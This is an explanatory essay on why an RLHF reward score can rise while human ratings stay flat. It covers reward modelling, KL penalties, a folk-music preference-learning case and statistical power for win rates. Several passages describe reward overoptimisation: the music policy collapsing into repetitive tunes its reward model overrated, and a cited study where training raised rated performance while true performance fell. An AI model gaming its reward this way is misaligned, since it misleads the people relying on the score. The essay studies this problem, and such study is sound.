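# Why a model's learned reward can rise while human ratings do not: alignment tax, wrong reward, or too little feedback

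## What does it mean for a reward score to rise while human ratings stay flat?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare outputs, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training pushes the language model towards outputs that the second network scores highly. Developers use it for goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as a helpful answer or a good summary. OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT and the first ChatGPT. It is still used, for example as one stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published recipe for training language models.

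Sometimes the reward score rises throughout training, but people who compare the new model's outputs with the old model's side by side prefer each about half the time. There are three competing explanations. Training may have damaged something else that the raters care about, which researchers call an alignment tax. The score may measure the wrong thing. Or there may have been too little human feedback, which can mean too few judgements to train the model that produces the score, or too few to detect an improvement afterwards.

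### The training procedure

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version of this for language models, using the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. The model being trained is called the *policy*, and it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt. Researchers measure how far the policy has drifted by comparing it with the *reference model*, a frozen copy from before the optimisation.

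In Ziegler and colleagues' work, the reference model first writes four outputs for each prompt, and human labellers pick the best one. The team had tried asking for absolute scores, but people found it hard to make fine numerical distinctions consistently. Later projects often asked for full rankings. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure in which labellers rank four to nine answers and the developers break each ranking into pairs, so nine answers give 36 comparisons. These human choices are the *training labels*. Ziegler and colleagues used about 5,000 of them to teach a writing style and 60,000 to teach summarisation.

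The next step fits the *reward model*, usually a pretrained language model whose final layer now outputs a single number. That number is the *reward score*. The fitting rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. For a prompt $x$ and two answers A and B, with reward scores $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$,

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

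Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Fitting adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$.

Only differences in score carry information. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 3.2 means nothing by itself. A difference between two answers to the same prompt does mean something, because it is a forecast of a human choice. If the policy's answer scores one point above the reference model's, the forecast is that people will prefer it almost three times in four. When ratings stay flat, that forecast has failed. (This reading applies to raw scores. Ziegler and colleagues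 rescaled theirs to have a variance of one, after which a point no longer has this meaning.)

In the last step the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update. The quantity that training pushes up is the reward score minus a penalty:

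$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the reference model's probability for the same answer, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is $2.3\beta$ points for an answer that the policy has made ten times as likely. The average log ratio over the policy's own answers is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the outputs varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In the style tasks, they also needed it to preserve coherence, because the labellers were judging only style.

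The penalised objective has an exact solution, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The solution shifts the reference model's probabilities towards high-scoring answers, so the average reward score must rise unless all the answers score the same. This holds for any reward model, even one that assigns each answer an arbitrary number. A rising reward score is therefore good evidence that the optimiser works, but rather weak evidence that the answers have improved.

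Some projects keep updating the reward model during training because, as the policy moves away from the reference model, it writes answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. In some runs, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting comparisons of the current policy's outputs and refitting the reward model. On one summarisation dataset, labellers preferred the policy from these runs 71% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's outputs. On the style tasks, the extra collection made no difference.

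### Best-of-n: using the reward model without training

Developers can also use a reward model without changing any weights. *Best-of-n* sampling draws $n$ outputs from the model and keeps the one with the highest reward score. The selected outputs follow a different distribution from the raw ones, so they too have a nonzero KL divergence from the reference model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute this divergence as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 for 16 samples and about 6 for 1,000.

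That formula can overstate the true divergence, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the gap grows without limit. This can happen when a model has only two possible answers to a prompt, each with probability one half. Drawing more samples can at most make selection always return the better answer, so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69, while the formula keeps growing with $n$. Comparing methods by KL divergence is also awkward, since Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation.

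Best-of-n sampling picks the output with the highest reward score from n samples, without changing the model's weights. So if the selected outputs score higher but people don't prefer them, damage to the weights can't be the cause.

### Score, ratings and quality

*Evaluation ratings* are the judgements people give after training to compare the trained model with a baseline, usually the reference model. The most common summary is the *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer the trained model's output. "Flat" ratings mean a win rate close to 50%.

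Training labels and evaluation ratings differ in how they are used, but they can otherwise be identical, with the same people answering the same question. During training, Ziegler and colleagues showed labellers two outputs from the reference model and two from the current policy, and counted how often the policy won. They then added those judgements to the reward model's training data. This reuse did no harm because each judgement had already been used to measure that policy. The researchers were more worried about relying on one pool of labellers for both purposes, which they called "perilous". With a shared pool, a good result shows that training has satisfied those labellers, but not whether their choices capture what the developers wanted.

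That last worry concerns quality itself, which ratings are supposed to measure but can misjudge. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) discusses an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which RLHF raised human evaluators' assessment of performance by 9.4 points, while a reference measure of true performance fell by 1.8. Raters could in principle also fail to notice a real improvement, leaving ratings flat while quality rose.

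During its training run, *Rufus-Air*, a current project, tracked the reward score on the training prompts, the reward score on prompts from a separate benchmark, Arena-Hard v2, and the average length of responses. It reported win rates on that benchmark separately. If the two reward scores rise together, the gain carries over to new prompts, but this doesn't establish that people would agree with the scores. A separate win rate is meant to catch cases where they wouldn't.

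### Objective mismatch

Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, use the term *objective mismatch* for the habit of treating these quantities as one. The term comes from model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent first learns to predict how its environment behaves and then uses the predictions to choose actions. Researchers found that the most accurate predictor did not necessarily lead to the best actions, because the two steps optimise different things.

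In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to agree with past comparisons, train a policy to score highly on it, and then evaluate the policy by a different measure. Lambert and Calandra observe that engineers commonly treat a rising reward as a sign that the model is improving. This assumes that later evaluations will track the reward score, "which is not proven". Their position paper reports no experiments, but each of the links it identifies between these stages can be examined separately.

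Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of human choices it predicts correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still give them scores so close together that training takes arbitrarily long to improve the policy. The reward score would barely move in that case, so the result doesn't explain why a score rises while human ratings stay flat. It does show that a reward model can predict preferences well and still be a poor training signal.

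The link between the reward model and the evaluation looks weaker still. Lambert and Calandra put reward models' usual accuracy on unseen comparisons at 60 to 75%. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable because people disagree. When Ziegler and colleagues themselves chose the best of four outputs, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The rest is error that training can exploit. If optimisation continues long enough, true quality can level off or fall while the reward score keeps climbing, a pattern called *overoptimisation*.

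The risk in the link between the policy and the evaluation is that training weakens abilities the reward model doesn't measure. Lambert and Calandra think this link contributes least to the mismatch, though it is the easiest to observe.

### The three explanations as exact claims

An *alignment tax* is a loss of other abilities or qualities caused by training a model towards human preferences. It would explain flat ratings if the policy improved in the quality the labels targeted but got worse by about as much in something else the raters value. In that case, raters who judge each quality separately should report a gain on the target and a loss elsewhere.

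An alignment tax can hide a gain only if the reward model does not detect the loss; otherwise the reward score would have stayed flat too. Such a loss can easily go undetected because, as Lambert and Calandra note, reinforcement learning can reduce performance on tasks that the data leave out. For example, a model trained only on requests for advice could get worse at arithmetic without any training prompt revealing it.

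A reward is *wrong* if its error would remain no matter how many labels of the same kind the developers added. Labellers might favour long or confident answers regardless of merit, in which case more labels would teach the reward model the same bias more precisely. The network might also be unable to represent the preferences in the data, which Lambert lists as approximation error. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) formalises the idea by splitting the learned reward into a true component and a spurious one, a feature that the preference data reward but that has no intrinsic connection with acceptable output. Its appendix constructs a case in which RLHF lowers the true rate of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive in training. If the reward is wrong, doubling the labels, refitting the reward model and training the policy again should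 raise the score once more but leave the ratings flat.

*Too little feedback* can mean too few training labels or too few evaluation ratings. If training labels are short, the reward model's errors come from its small sample, which Lambert calls estimation error, and more labels of the same kind should close the gap between score and ratings. If evaluation ratings are short, the training worked and people do prefer the new policy, but the evaluation has too little *statistical power*, the probability of detecting an improvement of a given size if it exists. Gao and colleagues note that estimating a preference rate accurately takes many human judgements, and more when the effect is small. More ratings of the same two models, with no retraining, should then make the win rate distinguishable from 50%. A developer who confuses the two shortages could spend the whole budget on new training labels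 when the existing model truly wins 55% of comparisons against its baseline.

These definitions depend on the phrase "of the same kind." Suppose a reward model has learned only from the reference model's outputs and misjudges the trained policy's answers, which are quite different. Thousands more comparisons of the old outputs might not help, in which case the problem would count as a wrong reward. But a few hundred comparisons of the policy's own answers might fix it, so a developer could also reasonably call it a shortage of feedback. Anyone who reports that "more labels didn't help" therefore needs to specify which outputs people compared.

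More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A small project could easily have a reward model that was trained on few labels and is biased toward long answers, a policy that has lost some factual accuracy, and an evaluation of only fifty comparisons. Fixing one problem may then produce no visible change. Better labels could produce a real gain that fifty ratings are too few to detect. More ratings could confirm a 50% win rate without showing that a gain and a loss of equal size had canceled out.

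## What happened in a small project where human ratings did not improve?

Between November 2019 and January 2020, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and researcher, tried to make a language model compose better folk tunes by training it on his own preferences. He worked alone, with two consumer graphics cards and the code that Ziegler and colleagues had released. He then compared the tuned model with an untuned one in a blind test and, if anything, preferred the untuned one. His newsletter, *January 2020 News* (2020), lists the project as a "Null Result". His full account, *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, includes the settings, the rating script and the ratings, so readers can check much of his diagnosis.

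### Tunes and ratings

Branwen's model wrote music in ABC notation, a text format that spells out a tune in letters under a few header lines for the title, metre and key. *GPT-2 Folk Music* describes how he first trained the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, to imitate existing tunes in this format. The larger of his two folk collections held about 205,000 different pieces. He was pleased with the results, so preference learning started from a model that was already competent. He hoped preference learning would make the tunes better than the collection's average, and less repetitive.

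He had tried poetry first but had given it up because poems took too long to rate and each one failed differently. They often failed in their meaning, which he doubted a reward model could learn from pairwise choices.

In each round, Branwen fitted a reward model to all the ratings so far, trained the policy against it with PPO, and then rated tunes from that run. He completed about 23 rounds. A script played him roughly ten seconds of each of two tunes, and he picked one or declared a tie. He could make about 200 ratings in an hour before he needed a rest, and the whole job took more than 40 hours. His count of 7,429 hand-rated pairs is too high, because he found no way to record a tie in OpenAI's data format and entered each tie twice, once as a win for each tune.

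The script also rated some pairs automatically. A tune lost if it would not convert to audio or if it contained a snippet from his handwritten blacklist of repetitive patterns. These automatic ratings brought the total to 25,508 and made up about 71% of the training labels. He intended a tie when both tunes were broken, but the published script checks the first tune before it checks the pair, so it records a win for the second. Because he shuffled the tunes, this error adds noise but no bias.

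### A score of −1 for almost every tune

When Branwen moved from poetry to music, training didn't work at all, and he wondered how the reward model could be so wrong. The cause was a rule in the code he had inherited. Ziegler and colleagues wanted their labellers to read text that stopped at the end of a sentence, so during training they gave a fixed score of −1 to any continuation without a full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens (the word fragments that the model reads and writes). ABC notation doesn't need full stops, and most tunes have none, so practically everything the policy wrote scored −1. According to Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a close reproduction of the same code, the program runs the reward model first and then overwrites its score, so the policy never received what the reward model had learned about music.

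The formula for the optimal policy shows how much damage such a rule can do. If every tune scores −1, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the same for all of them, and the optimal policy is the reference model. The result is worse if a few tunes happen to have a full stop in the right place. The code rescales scores to average zero on the reference model's outputs, so an average tune with the full stop scores one point higher than one without it. At OpenAI's starting penalty of $\beta = 0.15$, the optimal policy would raise the probability of the punctuated tune relative to the unpunctuated one by a factor of $e^{1/0.15}$, or nearly 800.

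This was a wrong reward, and more ratings could not have corrected it. Branwen found the rule when he reread the paper, and he deleted the step that applied it. The rule can't explain his final result, but until he found it, the reward model had seemed to be failing to learn.

### Collapse into repetition

With the rule gone, training ran, but if Branwen left it long enough, the policy usually collapsed into writing highly repetitive tunes, often ending with variants of a single tune. One example, titled "CreamPot", has a proper header and an opening G, then repeats the note C until the text ends. Branwen regards these tunes as adversarial examples, outputs that the reward model overrates and any listener would reject. He marked them down and refitted the reward model, but the next run would collapse into a slightly different pattern. Because a run could take a day and yield only a handful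 of usable counterexamples, most of the thousands of ratings may have been redundant.

He also suspected the KL penalty. He had weakened it at the start, cutting $\beta$ from 0.15 to 0.02 and raising the target KL divergence from 6 to 25, because the original setting seemed to keep the policy from exploring. When he strengthened the penalty again, training still failed, but with "a long steady state followed by a single abrupt collapse" instead of a gradual "double bounce".

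He writes little else about the course of training. He includes screenshots of the training logs, but the text gives no reward scores for the start or end of any run, or for the checkpoint he finally tested. He complains that each run took days before "any score improvements or divergence", which suggests that the score rose at times. The project is therefore better evidence of flat ratings than of a rising score.

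The collapses alone don't show whether the reward model was at fault. If PPO had found tunes that the reward model overrated, the score would have been high when the policy collapsed, but noisy updates can also wreck a policy, and then the score may well fall. Branwen's hardware limited him to batches of 18 tunes where the original code used 512, which makes noisy updates more likely. In *on learning to summarize*, a commentary on OpenAI's later work, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that his trouble with unstable reinforcement learning is compatible with a reward model that works well.

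When Hugging Face ran the same OpenAI code on a summarisation task, the reward rose but the outputs were visibly poor. They describe one run and collected no human ratings, so we can conclude only that this code can raise the reward while producing poor outputs.

### The blind test

For the final round, Branwen stopped training at about 7,000 steps, shortly before he expected a collapse. His script then played him 20 seconds each of a tune from this checkpoint and a tune from the untuned baseline, in random order. He preferred the tuned model's tune in 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44.3%. He reports 46%, possibly because he divided by 200 (which gives 46.5%), since he also describes the sample as about 200 pairs. Considering sampling error alone, the true win rate could be between roughly 38% and 51%, so the tuned model may have been somewhat worse or no different, but a large improvement is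 very unlikely.

Branwen was the only rater, and he had also supplied the training labels. He had therefore fitted the reward model to his own taste, which would normally raise the ratings he gave the tunes, so the failure is more striking. Other listeners might have judged the tunes differently.

He also tested only one checkpoint from one run, and reinforcement learning results can vary a lot with the random seed. Ziegler and colleagues omitted error bars from one comparison because they couldn't estimate the variation between training runs, which they considered the largest source of variance.

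The comparison also used different sampling methods for the two models. Branwen sampled the tuned model at a temperature of 0.95, which slightly favours likely tokens but doesn't exclude any. For the baseline he used top-p sampling at 0.95, which keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to 95%. That removes rare tokens that can spoil a tune, so it may have helped the baseline. He didn't use top-p for the tuned model because the option in OpenAI's code broke when he tried it. His modified version of that code did limit sampling to the 40 most likely tokens, which would have made the two methods more similar if he left that limit on for the test.

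It is also unclear whether the baseline was the same model that Branwen tuned. He tuned what he calls the "combined" model, which was trained on tunes from two websites. He calls the baseline "spaceless", his name for an earlier model trained on tunes from only one of them, The Session. The combined collection had no spaces either, so the name could fit both models. If the baseline was the earlier model, the two models he compared differed in their training data as well as in preference learning.

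### Why did it fail?

Branwen thinks the reward model didn't learn his taste well enough, and he mainly suspects it had too few ratings. OpenAI had used up to 60,000 labels for summarisation, which he considered an easier task. His runs offer some support. Early ones collapsed within about 3,000 steps, while some later ones lasted until 9,000, and he thought the adversarial tunes were gradually becoming more complex. But his blacklist and settings changed over the same months, so additional ratings may not explain the improvement. He doesn't report training on a quarter or half of the ratings to see whether the result got worse, so there is no trend from which to estimate how much more ratings would help.

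In the discussion below his post, nostalgebraist later added model size to this explanation. Larger models learn more from each label, and his had less than a sixth as many parameters as the one in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments. He doubted that the quality of his labels was at fault, asking "who better than me to rate my preferred ABC samples?"

He guesses that music might need 1 to 10 million ratings. At two a minute, one person would take more than 8,000 hours to give a million. This makes the diagnosis of too little feedback rather hard to refute, because he could not have collected enough ratings alone to count against it.

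The choice of pairs may have mattered as much as their number. OpenAI's labellers compared continuations of the same passage. Branwen compared unrelated tunes, which could differ in key, rhythm and melody, so one choice gave little indication of which difference had decided it. He likens a shared opening to using identical twins in an experiment, where far fewer subjects can reveal the same effect. I expect some gain from shared openings, though perhaps less than the twin analogy suggests, since Ziegler and colleagues point out that the right answer is least clear when outputs are similar.

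The automatic ratings are another possible cause. By the end, broken tunes made up most of the data, and Branwen worried that the reward model had learned mostly about syntax errors and too little about musical quality. He flagged the automatic ratings so that he could filter them out. Refitting the reward model without them could test this idea without any new listening, but he doesn't report doing this. *TuneJury*, a later open reward model for music, uses only human comparisons.

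He also regretted not tuning the hyperparameters, the settings that control training. The reward model usually took less than an hour to train, so he could have tried a few hundred configurations. He wondered whether the learning rate had been wrong all along. Small choices in this code can have large effects. When Hugging Face replaced TensorFlow's version of the Adam optimiser with PyTorch's, the policy changed about six times as much in the first updates, measured by approximate KL divergence.

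Too few ratings, uninformative pairs, too many automatic labels or a bad learning rate would each leave a reward model that doesn't reliably score good tunes above mediocre ones. The blind test doesn't show which of these problems occurred. It also doesn't show that the reward model was at fault, and Branwen reports no accuracy for it on ratings held out from training. If it had predicted those ratings well, PPO would be the more likely cause.

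One fault was unrelated to the reward. The model kept inserting stray spaces that made tunes invalid, despite hundreds of ratings against them. GPT-2 divides text into chunks designed for English, which apparently made correct ABC spacing hard to produce. ABC doesn't require spaces, so Branwen deleted every space from the training data and retrained the model by ordinary imitation. The errors disappeared, and he noticed the improvement immediately.

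An alignment tax is also possible. Branwen had the impression that preference learning reduced repetition, but he didn't prefer the tuned model's tunes overall. Some other quality may have got worse. His ratings can't show whether it did, because he recorded only which tune he preferred.

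## How many human comparisons are needed to show that ratings did not rise?

The tuned model won 93 of 210 comparisons in Branwen's blind test. Because win rates vary by chance, smaller improvements take more comparisons to detect. About 200 comparisons are enough to reliably detect a true win rate of 60%, but 55% takes almost 800 and 52% almost 5,000. Ruling out an improvement of a given size takes about as many comparisons as detecting it.

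### The standard error of a win rate

Suppose raters compare the trained model's output with the baseline's on $n$ different prompts, and the trained model's true win rate is $p$. Count each win as 1 and each loss as 0. A single result has variance $p(1-p)$, so the average of $n$ independent results has variance $p(1-p)/n$. The standard error, the typical distance between the observed and the true win rate, is the square root of that:

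$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \approx \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}} \quad \text{for } p \text{ near } 50\%.$$

With 100 comparisons the standard error is 5 percentage points, and with 400 it is 2.5. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed win rate, or about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ comparisons.

A test at the 5% level declares a difference when the observed win rate lies more than 1.96 standard errors, or $0.98/\sqrt{n}$, from 50%. Two equal models set off this alarm in one evaluation out of 20. Now suppose the true win rate is $50\% + \delta$. Observed win rates scatter around that value, and 80% of them land beyond the threshold if $\delta$ exceeds it by another 0.84 standard errors, or $0.42/\sqrt{n}$. So $\delta$ must be $1.40/\sqrt{n}$, which gives

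$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{4\delta^2} \approx \frac{1.96}{\delta^2}.$$

The constant matches the earlier 1.96 only by coincidence. Lee (2026) uses the same formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* but with 90% power, which raises the constant to 2.63.

| True win rate | δ | Comparisons for 80% power | Comparisons for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.20 | 49 | 66 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 196 | 263 |
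| 55% | 0.05 | 785 | 1,051 |
| 52% | 0.02 | 4,900 | 6,570 |
| 51% | 0.01 | 19,600 | 26,300 |

Language researchers have often used far fewer. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) surveyed human evaluations at EMNLP 2019, a large conference on language processing. Of 117 comparisons between a new model and a baseline, 69% used 100 items or fewer and only 18% used more than 200. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, gives a median of 100 texts. A pairwise test of that size has 80% power only if the true win rate is at least about 64%.

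Lee examined 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers. Each pair had at least 200 decisive judgements. The median distance from an even split was 32 points, and 26 judgements would have been enough to detect the difference in a typical pair. But six of the pairs were within 10 points of an even split, and the median pair among those six needed about 500 judgements. Those six are probably the better guide for comparing a policy with the reference model it came from, because the two models are closely related.

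### What 93 wins in 210 can show

The standard error for Branwen's test is 3.4 points, which gives an interval of roughly 38% to 51%. Two equal models would produce a split at least this uneven in about 11% of tests, so the result does not establish that preference learning made the tunes worse. It is strong evidence against an improvement, though. If the true win rate had been 55%, we would expect 93 wins or fewer in only about one test in 900.

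The result is evidence against a true win rate of 55%, even though the test was small, because well under half of the comparisons were wins. Had exactly half been wins, the interval would have run from 43% to 57%, and a true rate of 55% would have remained quite possible. Before Branwen started rating, the test had 80% power only for a true win rate near 60%, and about 30% power for 55%. But power depends on all the results a test might give, while the interval is calculated from the result it gave. For the same reason, Card and colleagues advise against computing power afterwards from the observed effect.

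A shortage of evaluation ratings is therefore a poor explanation for the music project's flat result, at least when judged by Branwen's own taste. Ties make little difference to this conclusion. If the 210 comparisons in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* include ten ties counted twice, as in the training labels, excluding them leaves 83 wins in 190 comparisons, or 43.7%, with an interval from 37% to 51%.

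### What win rate does the reward score predict?

A developer can test the human win rate against 50% and also against the win rate that the reward scores predict under the Bradley–Terry model.

If every answer from the policy scored 0.4 points above the reference model's answer to the same prompt, the predicted win rate would be $\sigma(0.4)$, or 60%. In practice the lead varies from prompt to prompt, and the prediction is the average over $M$ pairs of answers:

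$$\hat{p}_{\text{pred}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i) - r(x_i, y_i^{\text{ref}})\big).$$

This average is closer to 50% than $\sigma$ of the mean lead is, because $\sigma$ flattens out. A lead of six points adds hardly more to the win rate than a lead of four. If the leads follow a bell curve with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 1, the predicted win rate is 58%. With a standard deviation of 2, it is 56%. The prediction therefore requires the individual scores, so a project should keep them as well as the mean reward.

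Suppose 200 comparisons then give a win rate of 51%, with an interval from 44% to 58%. If the reward model predicted 60%, the ratings are inconsistent with it, because 60% lies outside the interval and a true win rate of 60% would produce a result this low only about once in 170 evaluations. A prediction of 55% is consistent with the ratings, since it lies inside the interval and would produce a result this low about one time in seven.

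The calculation requires reward scores on their original scale, not rescaled ones like those of Ziegler and colleagues. Suppose the scores were rescaled to a standard deviation of 1 and then rose by 0.4. If the original standard deviation was 2, the gain on the original scale is 0.8, which predicts a 69% win rate. If it was 0.5, the gain is 0.2, which predicts 55%. The gain must also be measured before subtracting the KL penalty, which is often already subtracted in training logs.

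The reward model must also be calibrated. When it gives an answer a 60% chance of winning, people should choose that answer about 60% of the time. A developer can check this on human choices that the reward model never saw, but calibration on the reference model's outputs may not hold on the trained policy's. If human choices contradict a prediction, the reward model misjudged these outputs for these raters, but the cause could be either a wrong reward or too few labels.

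Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, try to predict the human gain before any training. They take outputs that several people have rated, then reweight them towards high scores in the way that the KL-penalised optimum does. At a small KL divergence $d$, human-rated quality changes by approximately

$$A\sqrt{d} + Bd,$$

where $A$ is $\sqrt{2}$ times the correlation between scores and human ratings, times the standard deviation of the human ratings. A negative $B$ means that the gain is starting to level off. With a correlation of 0.3 and $d = 0.1$, the first term promises an improvement of 0.13 standard deviations.

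On several sets of rated summaries, translations and stories, the two-term forecast was more accurate than a forecast from $A$ alone. The method is still far from predicting the outcome of a normal RLHF run. Choi and colleagues checked it only up to a divergence of 0.1, while Ziegler and colleagues let their policies reach divergences of 6 and 10 on the style tasks. When Choi and colleagues actually trained a model, the gain was about half the idealised one, and they measured it with a second reward model rather than human ratings.

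### Why the score looks more certain than the ratings

A reward model can score 10,000 pairs of outputs with little compute. If the differences in reward within pairs have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of their mean is 0.015, and a mean gain of 0.4 is 27 standard errors above zero. With 200 human comparisons, even an observed win rate of 60% is less than three standard errors above 50%. When the two are plotted, the win rate therefore looks much noisier than the reward.

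The tiny standard error reflects only the uncertainty from sampling outputs. The measured gain is the sum of the true gain, the reward model's average error on these outputs, and sampling noise. Scoring more outputs reduces the noise but not the average error. For example, if a reward model adds a point to every long answer, scoring a million answers gives a very precise estimate that still includes the extra point.

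*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* reports an argument that automatic metrics may be more reliable than human ratings when the ratings are few. That is plausible for a metric that no model has been trained to maximise, since a small constant bias in the metric may mislead less often than a standard error of five points in the ratings. The argument doesn't apply to a reward model scoring the policy trained on it. Training favours outputs that the reward model overrates, so its average error on them is unlikely to stay small.

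Scores can still make human ratings go further. Suppose people rate a random sample of the pairs, while the reward model gives a predicted chance of winning, $f$, for all of them. A combined estimate of the win rate is

$$\hat{p} = \bar{Y}_{\text{rated}} + \lambda\big(\bar{f}_{\text{all}} - \bar{f}_{\text{rated}}\big),$$

where $\bar{Y}_{\text{rated}}$ is the observed win rate and $\lambda$ is a weight. If the rated sample happens to contain too many easy wins, the bracket is negative and corrects for it. A bias in the reward model appears in both averages and cancels, so the estimate stays centred on the human win rate even when the reward is wrong. Statisticians call this a control variate.

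The predictions only modestly reduce the number of human ratings needed. With the best weight and plenty of unrated pairs, the variance is multiplied by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the predictions and the human choices. If the predictions are yes-or-no and correct a fraction $a$ of the time, and wins and losses are about equally common, $\rho$ is $2a-1$. At the accuracies of 60 to 75% that Lambert and Calandra describe as usual, this reduces the ratings needed by 4% to 25%. A developer who needed 785 comparisons would still need about 590 to 750.

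### More prompts, more ratings or more raters?

The rule $1.96/\delta^2$ counts independent, decisive comparisons, and most evaluations have fewer of these than they have ratings. The simplest reason is ties, which Lee excludes. If raters declare a tie 30% of the time, getting 785 decisive comparisons takes about 1,120 comparisons. Counting each tie as half a win requires about the same number, because the win rate drops from 55% to 53.5% but the variance also falls. Lee found that ties are most common between closely matched models, which already need the most comparisons.

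Repeated ratings of one prompt also overlap in what they reveal. Suppose raters judge $N$ prompts $K$ times each. The policy's chance of winning differs between prompts, because it may have improved at some requests and not at others. Call the variance of these chances $\sigma_P^2$, and call the average variance of single judgements within a prompt $\sigma_R^2$. Then

$$\text{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{\sigma_P^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{NK}.$$

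Near a 50% win rate the two variances add up to 0.25. If the prompts account for 0.05 of that, a budget of 600 ratings buys the following:

| Design | Standard error | Equivalent independent comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 600 prompts, 1 rating each | 2.0 points | 600 |
| 200 prompts, 3 ratings each | 2.4 points | 429 |
| 60 prompts, 10 ratings each | 3.4 points | 214 |

For a fixed number of ratings, new prompts beat repeats. Even an unlimited number of ratings on the 60 prompts would leave a standard error of 2.9 points. Repeats pay off only when prompts are expensive, for instance when a doctor has to write each case. If a new prompt costs $c_P$ and a rating costs $c_R$, the best number of ratings per prompt is

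$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_P}{c_R}\cdot\frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_P^2}}.$$

With the variances above, this comes to four ratings per prompt if a prompt costs as much as four ratings. In most language-model evaluations, adding a prompt costs almost nothing, so one rating per prompt is best.

An evaluation needs several ratings per item if it measures how well a model reproduces the spread of human answers to each item, because one rating can't show a spread. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier studies in which more ratings per item made evaluations more reliable than more items did. In the paper's simulations with 350 chatbot conversations, some measures of this kind worked best with 40 to 100 ratings per conversation. But for plain accuracy on a collection of social-media comments, one rating per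 comment was the most efficient design. A win rate is a simple average like accuracy, so the accuracy result is more relevant here.

Card and colleagues also call for more raters per item, but they studied ratings on a scale, which different people use differently. They started from the usual design of 100 items with three raters each. In their simulations, given the variation they found in most of their datasets, that design was too weak to reliably detect differences between models smaller than a fifth of the scale. A project limited to 100 items can improve the design only by collecting more ratings per item.

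Taking a majority vote among repeated ratings changes what the evaluation measures. If each person has a 55% chance of preferring the policy's answer, a majority of three prefers it 57.5% of the time. A majority-vote win rate is therefore not directly comparable with the win rate that reward scores predict for one person's choice.

The number of people matters separately from the number of ratings. Two judgements by the same person are related even on different prompts, since that person may simply like the trained model's style. With a correlation $\rho$ between them, $n$ comparisons by one rater are worth

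$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent comparisons by people in general. Suppose $\rho$ is only 0.01, which means that the win rates of individual raters differ with a standard deviation of about 5 points. Branwen's 210 comparisons are then worth 68, and no amount of further listening on his part could be worth more than 100. His result stays just as precise as a measurement of his own taste. As an estimate for listeners in general, the interval would widen to roughly 32% to 56%, and a true win rate of 55% would be possible again. Nobody has measured this correlation for folk tunes, so the figures only illustrate how much can depend on it.

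Having more listeners largely solves this problem. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,180 judgements from 106 people, about 30 each, on how closely transcriptions matched piano recordings. If each person's judgements had the same correlation of 0.01, the 3,180 would be worth about 2,470 independent comparisons.

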